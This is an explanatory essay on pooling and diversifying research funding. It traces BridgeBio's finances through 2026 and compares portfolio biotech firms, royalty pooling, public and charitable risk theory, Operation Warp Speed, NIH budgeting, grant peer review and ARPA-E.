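A second drug then helped BridgeBio raise money on the stock market again. In March 2023 infigratinib, a treatment for the most common cause of dwarfism, did well in a phase 2 trial. The company's shares rose from $10.87 to $18.55, and it sold $150 million of new shares that week. This is probably the best evidence from BridgeBio that owning several drugs helped.

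The larger recovery came from acoramidis. In July 2023 the drug met its second goal, and the shares rose from $18.22 to $32.52. In January 2024 BridgeBio raised $500 million from two investment firms in return for 5% of acoramidis sales until the firms had received $950 million. It also licensed the European rights to Bayer for $310 million in near-term payments. Both deals happened because one drug had worked. If acoramidis had failed again, BridgeBio would have had to keep three other late-stage programmes going for three more years with heavy debts and no product to sell. It might have managed this, but there is no way to tell from its history.

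### BridgeBio in late 2026

By the end of 2025, BridgeBio had won FDA approval for three products, according to its 2025 *Form 10-K*. It sold Nulibry, a treatment for an extremely rare metabolic disorder, to another company in 2022. Truseltiq, a form of infigratinib for bile duct cancer, is no longer on the market. The FDA approved the third, acoramidis, in November 2024. BridgeBio sells it as Attruby in the United States, and partners sell it as Beyonttra in Europe and Japan.

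The FDA approved a fourth drug, Welgemda, on 23 November 2026. It is the first treatment for any form of limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, a group of inherited diseases that weaken the muscles (FDA, 2026). The main trial had 112 patients. The drug's price is nearly $1 million a year, and analysts expect it to be a blockbuster (Gardner, 2026, *FDA approves BridgeBio muscular dystrophy drug*). That usually means annual sales of more than $1 billion. BridgeBio had identified just over 500 American patients with a genetic diagnosis (Edgeman, 2026, *What BridgeBio Pharma (BBIO) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). Treating all of them at full price would bring in about $500 million a year, so the analysts must expect doctors to find many more patients or other countries to buy the drug.

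The FDA is due to decide on infigratinib for dwarfism in February 2027 and on encaleret for a disorder that causes low blood calcium in May 2027. Both drugs did well in phase 3 trials. If the FDA approves them, BridgeBio will have a much stronger claim to be a diversified company than it has had.

For now, BridgeBio depends on acoramidis. The drug provided about 95% of the company's $502.1 million of revenue in 2025, counting sales, royalties and payments from partners, and almost 99% of its $353.2 million of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. BridgeBio warns shareholders that its business is "substantially dependent" on the drug.

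Revenue has grown quickly, but the company has yet to make a steady profit. It lost $732.9 million in 2025, and its losses since it began came to $3.8 billion. Edgeman reports an operating loss of only $11.6 million in the third quarter of 2026, but revenue that quarter included a one-time $75 million payment from Bayer. Without that payment, the loss would have been about $87 million.

BridgeBio's debts are also larger than they were in 2021. At the end of 2025 it owed lenders $1.9 billion and had another $866 million of obligations to investors who had bought a share of its future royalties or sales. It issued $632.5 million more in convertible notes in January 2026, according to BridgeBio (2026). By the end of September it held $1.5 billion in cash and investments, the most it has ever reported.

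#### Costs against the example

Kumar and colleagues' rare-disease example implies a cost of $300 million per approval and allows $75 million for a drug's entire development. According to these accounts, BridgeBio exceeded that $75 million in a single year, spending $122.7 million in 2025 on infigratinib for two growth disorders.

BridgeBio had lost about $630 million for each success, counting the three drugs approved by the end of 2025 and three more with good phase 3 results. The losses include interest and the cost of launching Attruby, and are net of income from sales and partners, so they don't measure research costs alone. Still, an investor who relied on the example would have expected to need far less money.

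#### A smaller pool than before

BridgeBio has moved away from early-stage research, the part of drug development that megafunds were meant to rescue. In 2024 it turned its cancer programmes into a separate company, now called BridgeBio Oncology Therapeutics, with $200 million from outside investors. It also moved a group of early programmes into another company, GondolaBio, and keeps a minority stake in both. Research spending outside its four main drugs fell from $160 million in 2024 (32% of its research budget) to $96 million in 2025 (21%).

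Kumar and colleagues explain the cancer deal by saying they had noticed for some time that investors would accept a lower return on shares in one part of the business than on shares in the parent. Megafund theory predicts the opposite, that investors will accept a lower return on a pool than on its parts. They suggest that investors may be biased or may find a complicated company hard to value. The pattern also fits the objection that investors can diversify for themselves and would rather choose which drugs to own.

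### What shareholders earned

BridgeBio's shares traded at $91.95 on 9 July 2026, according to FinancialContent's *BridgeBio Pharma, Inc* (2026). An investor who paid $17 in 2019 would have earned about 27% a year, or about 24% without the shares' 17% jump on 9 July. One who bought just before the bad news of December 2021 would have earned about 20% a year, and one who bought at the end of the day the news came out would have earned about 53%.

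BridgeBio's shares ended 2025 near $77, about four and a half times the 2019 offering price. XBI, a fund of biotechnology shares, rose by roughly 40% over the same period. The year-end price is calculated from the Associated Press' *BridgeBio Pharma* (2026), which put the shares at $68.31 in February 2026, down 11% since the start of the year.

BridgeBio has done far better than its industry, but this is one company's return, and most of it came from one drug. At the end of 2022, after seven years of work on a large portfolio, the same comparison would have shown the company doing far worse than its industry. If pooling had reduced risk as the theory predicts, the share price would have fluctuated much less.

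### Roivant and Centessa

Roivant Sciences, founded in 2014, also puts its drugs into separate subsidiaries. It buys many of these drugs from large companies that have lost interest in them. Its first well-known subsidiary, Axovant, paid GlaxoSmithKline $5 million up front for an Alzheimer's drug and raised $315 million by listing its shares in 2015. The drug failed in phase 3 in September 2017, and Axovant's shares lost about three-quarters of their value in a day.

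Roivant had a failure much like BridgeBio's, but it had left Axovant as a separate listed company, so outside shareholders took part of the loss. Roivant had also just raised $1.1 billion from investors led by SoftBank. In 2019 it agreed to sell its stakes in five subsidiaries, along with some of its own shares, to a Japanese drug company for $3 billion.

Roivant's greatest success came from a bowel-disease drug that it licensed from Pfizer in late 2022. Less than a year later, Roche agreed to pay $7.1 billion for the subsidiary that held the rights, and Roivant's share was about $5.2 billion. Roivant's stock began trading at about $10 in 2021 and was a little above $20 at the end of 2025, while the biotech index fund XBI hardly changed. Roivant sells successful drugs more readily than BridgeBio does, which brings in cash for new projects and keeps a single drug from dominating the portfolio.

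Centessa was an even more direct attempt at pooling. The venture firm Medicxi formed it in 2021 by merging ten small companies, most of them focused on a single drug or biological pathway. Centessa raised $250 million privately and another $330 million by selling shares to the public at $20 each. It dropped its most advanced drug, for kidney disease, in 2022, and its shares fell below $4. In 2024 it also dropped a haemophilia drug that had become its lead programme.

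Centessa's remaining value was mainly in a group of drugs for narcolepsy and other sleep disorders, which came from one of the original ten companies. Good trial results lifted its shares above $20 again by the end of 2025. Pooling did help, because an investor who had chosen one of the ten companies at random would probably have lost nearly everything. But anyone who bought at the public offering waited more than four years to break even.

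### Royalty Pharma and the bond market

Royalty Pharma, founded in 1996, is the largest company that pools income from drugs. It buys rights to a percentage of a drug's sales, usually after the drug has won approval or has done well in late trials. In 2014 it bought royalties on several cystic fibrosis drugs for $3.3 billion from the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, a charity that had helped fund the early research. It collected about $2.8 billion from all its royalties in 2024.

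Bond investors readily lend to a business like this. In 2020 Royalty Pharma issued $6 billion of bonds at an average interest rate of just over 2%, with ratings high enough for cautious institutions to buy them. Its shares have moved much less than BridgeBio's. They went on sale at $28 in 2020 and were at about $38 at the end of 2025, a return of roughly 8% a year including dividends.

That low but fairly steady return is close to what a megafund was supposed to offer, though Royalty Pharma mostly avoids the early-stage risk. It can still help early research indirectly, because a charity or university that expects to sell its royalties has more reason to fund a drug.

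Loans backed by too few drugs can go wrong even when the drugs are already approved. In 2000 Royalty Pharma organised a trust that borrowed against Yale University's royalties on a single HIV drug, Zerit. Sales fell short of forecasts, and by the end of 2002 the trust had to start repaying its lenders ahead of schedule. Royalty Pharma's next deal of this kind, in 2003, pooled royalties on 13 drugs.

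### Has anyone issued bonds backed only by early research?

Kumar and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no biotechnology company had managed to issue publicly rated debt backed by drug programmes in the way the 2012 paper proposed, and there is no public sign that any has since.

BridgeBio's loan of November 2021 came closest to the proposal, because results from early trials determined how much it could borrow. But it was a private loan to a whole company, and lenders could hope to be repaid from future share sales or a late-stage drug as well as from the early programmes. The convertible notes were further from the proposal, since their buyers wanted a chance to own shares.

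Like Cho and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues blame the lack of widely accepted risk models, which is probably part of the explanation. But BridgeBio is also an awkward example to show a rating agency. Its most valuable asset lost most of its value overnight, and for more than a year the company had trouble raising money at a reasonable price. BridgeBio did not default on its debt, but a bond buyer who wanted safety would have been worried in 2022.

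### Funds for one area of medicine

Some funds limit themselves to one kind of disease. The Dementia Discovery Fund began in 2015 with money from the British government, a charity and several large drug companies, and had raised about £250 million by 2018. Bill Gates invested $50 million. The fund starts and supports companies that study many causes of dementia, partly because so many earlier projects had relied on the amyloid hypothesis.

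One of the fund's investments, Alector, went public in 2019. In October 2025, Alector's leading drug, for a type of dementia that often begins in middle age, failed in phase 3. One failure is weak evidence about how a fund with many companies has performed, and the fund may have sold its Alector shares before then. The fund's full returns aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether spreading money across different causes has paid off.

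More than 20 drug companies set up the AMR Action Fund in 2020 with about $1 billion to invest in new antibiotics. It aims to bring two to four of them to patients by 2030. The fund can spread the scientific risk, but all its antibiotics share a commercial problem. Doctors try to save a new antibiotic for infections that nothing else will cure, so even a good one may sell very little. Achaogen, an American company, won approval for an antibiotic in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019.

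The fund's backers know this and have asked governments to change how they pay for antibiotics. Until that happens, the fund has much the same problem as the simulated vaccine pool. Its returns aren't public either, and it is too early to judge the fund by approvals.

### The danger of judging by survivors

BridgeBio, Roivant and Royalty Pharma are well known partly because they did well. Suppose that 20 companies each invest $1 billion in a pool of drugs. After ten years, five are worth $6 billion each and the other 15 are worth $200 million each. The five successful companies, which people write articles about, have earned 19.6% a year, but all 20 together have earned only 5.1% a year, less than most pension plans need.

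A fairer test uses a list of companies made before their results were known. Kumar and colleagues name six other companies built around portfolios of drugs: Biohaven, ElevateBio, Gossamer Bio, Nimbus, PureTech and Roivant. They cite a report by the consulting firm McKinsey that found such companies had raised about $6 billion by August 2020 and were worth about $20 billion. The $20 billion was a valuation rather than money returned to investors, and biotechnology shares were approaching a peak, after which they fell by half.

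The companies' fortunes have varied widely since then:

| Company | What happened after August 2020 |
|---|---|
| Biohaven | Pfizer bought it for about $11.6 billion in 2022, mainly for its migraine drugs |
| Nimbus | Takeda agreed in 2022 to pay $4 billion up front for one drug, a treatment for psoriasis |
| Roivant | Received about $5.2 billion from Roche's purchase of one subsidiary |
| PureTech | Made about $1.1 billion from an $18.5 million investment in one company, Karuna, but its own shares fell by about half between 2020 and 2025 |
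| Gossamer Bio | Listed its shares at $16 in 2019, and they traded near $1 in 2024 |

(ElevateBio was privately owned, so it had no share price to follow.) Four of the five had a very large success, each coming mainly from one drug or one group of related drugs. This looks much more like the pools in which a few projects produce nearly all the value than like the 150-drug example, where every success is worth the same. PureTech's experience shows that even an enormous success may not reward shareholders if investors dislike the rest of the portfolio or distrust what the managers will do with the money.

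The list has its own bias, since it includes only companies that were still operating and fairly prominent in 2020. Allied Minds, which turned research from American universities and government laboratories into companies, listed in London in 2014 at 190 pence a share and rose to several times that price within a year. In 2017 it stopped funding seven of its subsidiaries at once, and in 2022 it left the stock exchange, having lost most of its value. It also had a broad portfolio of long shots and a rationale for pooling them, but none of its subsidiaries made enough money to cover the losses on the rest.

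## Should governments and charities diversify research in the same way?

Private investors pool research projects because they dislike volatility. Governments and charities fund research for its benefits to society, so they may have no reason to avoid volatility. Suppose one programme has a 5% chance of saving 20,000 lives and another is certain to save 1,000. Both save 1,000 lives on average, so a funder that counts every life equally should value the two programmes equally. Pooling many risky programmes would make the total number of lives saved more predictable but would not raise the average.

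### Sharing the risk among taxpayers

Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind (1970), in *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions*, gave the classic argument that governments can ignore a project's risk. Private investors usually pay less than the expected value for a risky asset. Arrow and Lind argued that a government need not value a project below its expected return if enough people share the gains and losses, because each person's share is then too small to worry about.

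*Risk sharing markets* gives a formula for the amount that each of n taxpayers would pay to avoid an equal share of the risk:

aσ² / (2n²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the project's payoff and a measures how much people dislike risk. The total cost of the risk to all taxpayers is n times the cost per person, or aσ²/(2n), which approaches zero as n grows. Gallagher and Snow, in *Evaluating uncertain public projects*, treat this fall in the total as the decisive part of the argument, since a small cost per person could still add up to a large one.

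The single drug in the 2012 example has an expected payoff of $614 million and a standard deviation of $2.7 billion. If 1.5 million people with incomes of $50,000 and a typical dislike of risk (a relative risk aversion of 2) shared the payoff, the risk would cost them about $96 million in total. If 150 million such people shared it, the total cost would be about $1 million, which the government could ignore.

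A government that accepts this argument would discount the drug's payoff at the risk-free rate. At 4%, the drug would need only a 2.4% chance of success to break even.

But under the capital asset pricing model, a well-diversified shareholder should accept the same rate if the drug's payoff has no link to the economy. So by Arrow and Lind's argument, governments have an advantage over investors who can't diversify, but not necessarily over the stock market.

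### When sharing doesn't remove the risk

The argument holds only if a project's payoff is independent of people's incomes. *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem* restricts the risk-free rate to projects whose benefits are independent of economy-wide risk. A new industrial process might be worth most in a boom, when people need extra income least. A vaccine could be worth more than its expected payoff suggests, because it may be most valuable in a pandemic, when incomes have fallen.

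Taxes can also tie each person's gain from a project to their income, even if the science has nothing to do with the economy. Foldes and Rees (1977), in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, point out that governments don't hand out project profits in equal shares. If a successful project pays for a 1% cut in everyone's income tax, someone who owes $20,000 gains $200 and someone who owes $2,000 gains $20. They conclude that the theorem holds only in very restricted circumstances.

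The objection about public goods matters more for research. A public good, such as knowledge, is something one person can use without leaving less for others. A discovery that makes each person $1,000 better off does so whether the population is one million or 100 million, so a larger population doesn't reduce anyone's risk.

That risk may still be small. If the discovery has a 5% chance of success and would be worth $1,000 to each person, someone with a $50,000 income and the same dislike of risk would value the chance at only about 2% less than its expected value of $50. If success were worth $20,000 to each person, the reduction would be about 28%. The government can therefore nearly ignore risk for most individual projects, but not for a programme that could transform everyone's standard of living.

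### Charities and rare successes

Coefficient Giving, an American funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, applies similar reasoning to charity. In 2016 it said it was open to work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. Its *Hits-Based Giving* now describes a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths and one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 as equally promising.

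The comparison is correct if the funder knows the odds. If the true chance is 2%, the risky grant prevents only 100 deaths on average. Coefficient Giving suspects its estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and accepts this as a practical reason to prefer safer grants.

It supports its approach with past successes, including the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the birth control pill. It also cites its own support from 2017 for David Baker, who later won a Nobel Prize for protein design. Baker was already a leader in the field, so the grant may have been less of a long shot than it sounds.

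Coefficient Giving also lists disappointments. Its grants for gene drives, which spread altered genes through wild mosquitoes, have advanced the science but have not yet saved lives. A list of examples, good or bad, can't show what share of grants succeed. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out. Without such a count, the argument for accepting failure is much stronger than the evidence that any particular charity is good at choosing which risks to take.

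### Other reasons to spread the money

A funder that doesn't mind volatility may still want many projects. One reason is diminishing returns. Suppose the first $50 million spent on disease A saves 1,000 lives and the next $50 million saves 400, while the first $50 million spent on disease B saves 600. Spending $100 million on A saves 1,400 lives, and splitting it equally between A and B saves 1,600. Splitting the money is better even though the outcomes are certain.

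A funder may also want at least one solution to a problem. If only the first success has value, the Nth project helps only if it succeeds and the other N − 1 all fail. With independent projects, the funder should add another as long as:

p(1 − p)^(N−1) × V > C

Here p is the chance of success, V is the value of a solution and C is the cost of a project. In the 2012 example, p is 5% and V/C is about 61.5. If the funder ignores the ten-year delay, it should stop at 22 projects, because the 22nd adds about $1.05 of expected value per dollar and the 23rd adds just under $1.

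| How the funder values a solution | Value today | Projects worth funding | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the delay | $12.3 billion | 22 | 68% |
| Discounting at 4% | $8.3 billion | 15 | 54% |
| Discounting at 10% | $4.7 billion | 4 | 19% |
| Ignoring the delay, with ten times the value | $123 billion | 67 | 97% |

An investor who earns $12.3 billion from every success would want all 150 drugs, but a funder that needs only one solution would be spending $30 billion on all of them to get something worth $12.3 billion. The discount rate matters a great deal here, so Arrow and Lind's argument is important even for a funder that doesn't care about a steady return.

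A shared obstacle, like the one facing fusion designs, lowers the number of projects worth funding. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an approach can work at all, and each project has a 10% chance of success if it can. Then only 11 projects are worth funding instead of 22, because repeated failures suggest that the approach is wrong. The rest of the money would be better spent on a different approach.

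In practice, a second success is rarely worthless. A second drug may help patients who can't take the first, lower the price, or add to the supply.

### Operation Warp Speed

The American government faced this kind of problem in 2020, when it set up Operation Warp Speed to develop Covid-19 vaccines faster. Moncef Slaoui and Matthew Hepburn, who helped lead the programme, explained its strategy that August in the New England Journal of Medicine. They wanted two candidates from each of four technologies, so that a problem with one company or technology wouldn't leave the country without a vaccine. The government also paid for factories before trial results came in, accepting that it would lose the money if a vaccine failed so that people could get a successful one months earlier.

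The programme ended up with six main candidates from three technologies:

| Technology | Candidate | Outcome in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger RNA | Pfizer–BioNTech | Authorisation in December 2020 |
| Messenger RNA | Moderna | Authorisation in December 2020 |
| Viral vector | Johnson & Johnson | Authorisation in February 2021, with tight limits from May 2022 because of rare blood clots |
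| Viral vector | AstraZeneca | No authorisation; linked to similar clots elsewhere |
| Protein | Novavax | Authorisation in July 2022 |
| Protein | Sanofi–GSK | No authorisation |

(Pfizer paid for its own development, but the government agreed in July 2020 to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if the vaccine won authorisation.)

Vaccines that used the same technology had similar results. Both messenger RNA vaccines succeeded quickly, both viral vector vaccines had the same rare side effect, and both protein vaccines were late. Six candidates are too few to measure a correlation, but the pattern supports the decision to spread money across technologies.

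Spreading vaccine projects across technologies can make at least one success much more likely. Suppose each technology has a 50% chance of being suitable, and each vaccine based on a suitable technology has a 40% chance of success. Developing six vaccines with one technology gives a 48% chance of at least one success. Developing two with each of three technologies raises that to 69%, for the same money and with the same 20% chance for each vaccine.

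In the New York Times in May 2020, economists Susan Athey, Michael Kremer and colleagues recommended that the government back far more candidates, 15 to 20. The first-success rule can justify numbers this high. If each candidate costs $2 billion and has an independent 20% chance of success, and a working vaccine is worth $1 trillion to the country, the government should fund 21. Going from six to 21 would cost another $30 billion and raise the chance of at least one success from 74% to 99%, a gain worth about $250 billion.

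Warp Speed succeeded with fewer, but that doesn't show that six was the right number, because a smaller portfolio can succeed by luck. It also doesn't show that governments should fund other research this way. As Savona and colleagues note, most ambitious research has no pressing crisis to justify the cost.

### Portfolio theory at the National Institutes of Health

In *Estimating the NIH Efficient Frontier* (2012), Bisias, Lo and Watkins applied Markowitz's method directly to public science. The NIH, the main American funder of medical research, has separate institutes for different diseases. The paper estimates which division of the NIH's money among seven disease groups would have given the highest average return for each level of volatility. Economists call that set of best choices the *efficient frontier*.

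They measured benefits by *years of life lost*, which counts how much earlier people die than they would be expected to. A disease that kills someone with 30 years left costs 30 years. For each group, they calculated:

return = fall in years of life lost × national income per person / earlier research funding

They adjusted the years of life lost for population growth and measured the change over a five-year period that began 9 to 16 years after the funding. For each disease, they chose the delay that gave the best statistical fit. The funding data covered 1965 to 2005, and the data on deaths covered 1979 to 2007.

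Average returns ranged from 9.8 for heart, lung and blood diseases to −1.7 for diseases of the nervous system. The NIH's actual budget was 17% less volatile than an equal split and had a similar average return. Bisias and colleagues estimated that a different budget could have raised the average return by 89–119% at the same volatility, or cut volatility by 22–35% at the same return.

Some of the recommended budgets look strange. The least volatile one allocated 58% of the money to mental health and substance abuse, 25% to the nervous system, 16% to cancer and nothing to heart disease. Mental health research looked safe because the years of life lost to those conditions barely changed, which is a poor reason to fund it. Another budget, with 172% more return and 27% more volatility than the NIH's, split all the money among cancer; heart, lung and blood diseases; and maternal and child health.

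Bisias and colleagues acknowledge many weaknesses in their analysis. Deaths are an incomplete measure of illness, and they also depend on private research, medical care, income and behaviour. A fall in smoking, for example, can make heart research look more effective than it is. The negative return for nervous system research came mostly from rising dementia deaths, some of which may reflect progress against heart disease, since people who survive it can live long enough to die of dementia. Returns on HIV research were so extreme after new drugs arrived that Bisias and colleagues left HIV out of the main results.

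The data are also very thin for this purpose. Each disease had 24 returns, one per year, but each return covered five years, so neighbouring returns counted most of the same deaths. That leaves roughly five separate periods from which to estimate seven averages, seven variances and 21 covariances.

The method may also address the wrong problem. If taxpayers can ignore most research risk, the government should choose the highest expected return, which in this model means giving the entire budget to heart, lung and blood diseases. The model reaches this absurd answer because it assumes that doubling a field's budget doubles its benefits, when returns actually diminish as the best projects get funded. Penalizing variance keeps the model's budgets from being this extreme, but diminishing returns are the better reason for the NIH to fund many fields. Bisias and colleagues present the study as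 a proof of concept, and the evidence doesn't support much more than that.

### Do grant panels avoid risky research?

The NIH can spread risk over thousands of grants, but its reviewers judge proposals one at a time, which Markowitz advised investors not to do with shares.

In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined 103,164 cycles of the NIH's standard research grants between 1980 and 2015. They measured each project's risk in four ways, then compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth, allowing for differences between scientists, institutions and grants.

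| Measure of risk | How much less often the riskiest grants won renewal |
|---|---|
| Unusually good or bad results | 9.5 percentage points |
| Challenging earlier work instead of building on it | 11.1 points |
| Moving away from the scientist's own past research | 6.9 points |
| Differing from what others in the field study | 4.0 points |

The penalty was larger for new investigators. But more novel projects were renewed more often, so panels don't seem to reject ideas simply for being new.

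Some of this caution may be sensible, because the first measure includes projects that produced almost nothing, and a panel should be reluctant to renew those. But among renewed grants, later patents cited the riskier ones more often. Azoulay and Greenblatt take this as a sign that panels set the bar too high for risky work. The evidence is suggestive, but an average across all renewed grants doesn't show how well those that narrowly missed renewal would have done.

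Direct tests of whether funders avoid risky research are rare because researchers usually can't see the proposals that the NIH rejected (Stephan and Franzoni, 2023). Other evidence mostly suggests that funders do avoid it. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites a study that found a penalty for high-risk proposals at the European Research Council. *Peer review* (2022) describes an experiment with mock reviews in which a proposal's risks predicted reviewers' scores better than its strengths did. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) reports that reviewers tended to favour abstracts written with AI help. One of the researchers suggests this may be because AI helps proposals fit a template that rewards incremental work.

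#### Special programmes and golden tickets

Stephan and Franzoni divide proposed reforms into special programmes for risky research and changes to peer review. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Institute for High-Reward Research* proposes a special programme that would spend at least $100 million a year on qualified scientists whose work other funders overlook. It cites scientists such as Katalin Karikó, who struggled to get NIH money for research that later contributed to Covid-19 vaccines and won a Nobel Prize. Such cases show that review panels reject some brilliant ideas, but funders can't use them to estimate how many poor ideas they would have to support to find another brilliant one.

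Changes to peer review often target score averaging. *Choose Your Moments* explains that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, so averaging disadvantages them. One remedy is a "golden ticket", which lets a single reviewer fund a proposal that the others would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used one since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials in its 2027 budget request.

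Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, compared two rules for choosing among 10,625 papers that a computer science conference had rejected. One rule chose papers with a single unusually enthusiastic reviewer, and the other chose those with the highest average score. When each rule could add 10% to the number of accepted papers, the papers chosen by average score ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in later citations. Choosing papers with a single enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as a lottery.

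That is a setback for golden tickets, but conference papers are finished work, while grant proposals describe work that may fail. The test also used average citation percentiles, which can't exceed 100 however important a paper becomes. They therefore understate how far the best papers exceed the rest, which a funder hoping for one enormous success in a hundred attempts needs to know.

Even the average score is unreliable near the cut-off. Wang cites an Australian study in which 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have gone unfunded with different reviewers. Extra money let one NIH institute fund 165 grants that it would have rejected based on their rankings, and their citations per dollar were not clearly worse than those of higher-ranked grants. If the next projects in line are about as good as the last ones funded, returns haven't diminished much, and a larger budget may do more good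 than a better way of choosing projects.

### ARPA-E

The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, lets individual programme directors choose projects. Outside experts score the proposals, but the directors don't have to follow the scores. Directors serve three-year terms, so they have less reason to make safe choices to protect a long career.

In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) analysed 1,216 proposals submitted to one agency from 2009 to 2015. Of 165 completed projects, 55% would not have been funded if the agency had ranked proposals by average score. Directors tended to choose proposals that at least one reviewer rated very highly, even if another gave them a low score. In interviews, directors also described a culture of taking risks.

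The low-scoring projects did as well as the others on early measures such as publications, patent applications and private funding. That is encouraging, but most breakthroughs in energy take longer than the five or so years in the data. There were also no results for high-scoring proposals that the directors rejected, which might have done better still. (Kearney works for a venture firm that invests in some companies ARPA-E has funded.)

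The agency also manages projects after choosing them, somewhat as a megafund would. Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found in *Know when to fold 'em* that staff often changed budgets and schedules, and responded more to poor results than to good ones. Staff expand projects as well as cut them, and in the 2024 data the average award grew from $2.14 million to $2.38 million and the average project length from 2.2 years to 2.7.

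ARPA-E has provided more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects since 2009, or about $2.5 million each, according to a National Academies review described in *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026). The projects led to at least 173 companies, which raised another $15.2 billion from private investors. That figure doesn't show what investors or the public got back, and some of the companies might have raised the money without ARPA-E. Still, the small grants fit Nelson's argument for trying many designs while tests are cheap, and they leave the expensive later stages to funders with more money.

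ARPA-E is still experimenting with how it chooses research. In December 2026 it launched FASTER, which aims to speed up funding decisions and find opportunities outside its existing programmes, according to *ARPA-E Launches FASTER to Accelerate the Discovery of Breakthrough Energy Technologies* (Patel, 2026).

Government agencies have a political reason to care about volatility even if taxpayers don't. Azoulay and Greenblatt note that public funders may feel pressure to show steady success. If an agency starts ten independent projects a year, each with a 5% chance of success, about 60% of years will produce no successes. With 100 such projects a year, fewer than 1% will. The larger pool makes the budget easier to defend, whether or not it does more good per dollar.

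But all of ARPA-E's projects share the risk that the agency will lose its funding. Its annual budget has ranged from about $200 million to $450 million. Hiar reports that President Trump has repeatedly tried to eliminate the agency or cut its funding. However, Bittle (2026) reported in August, in *US companies are on the cusp of big climate solutions*, that Trump seemed inclined to keep it. A cut could stop good and bad projects alike, and adding more projects to the same budget would not reduce that risk.
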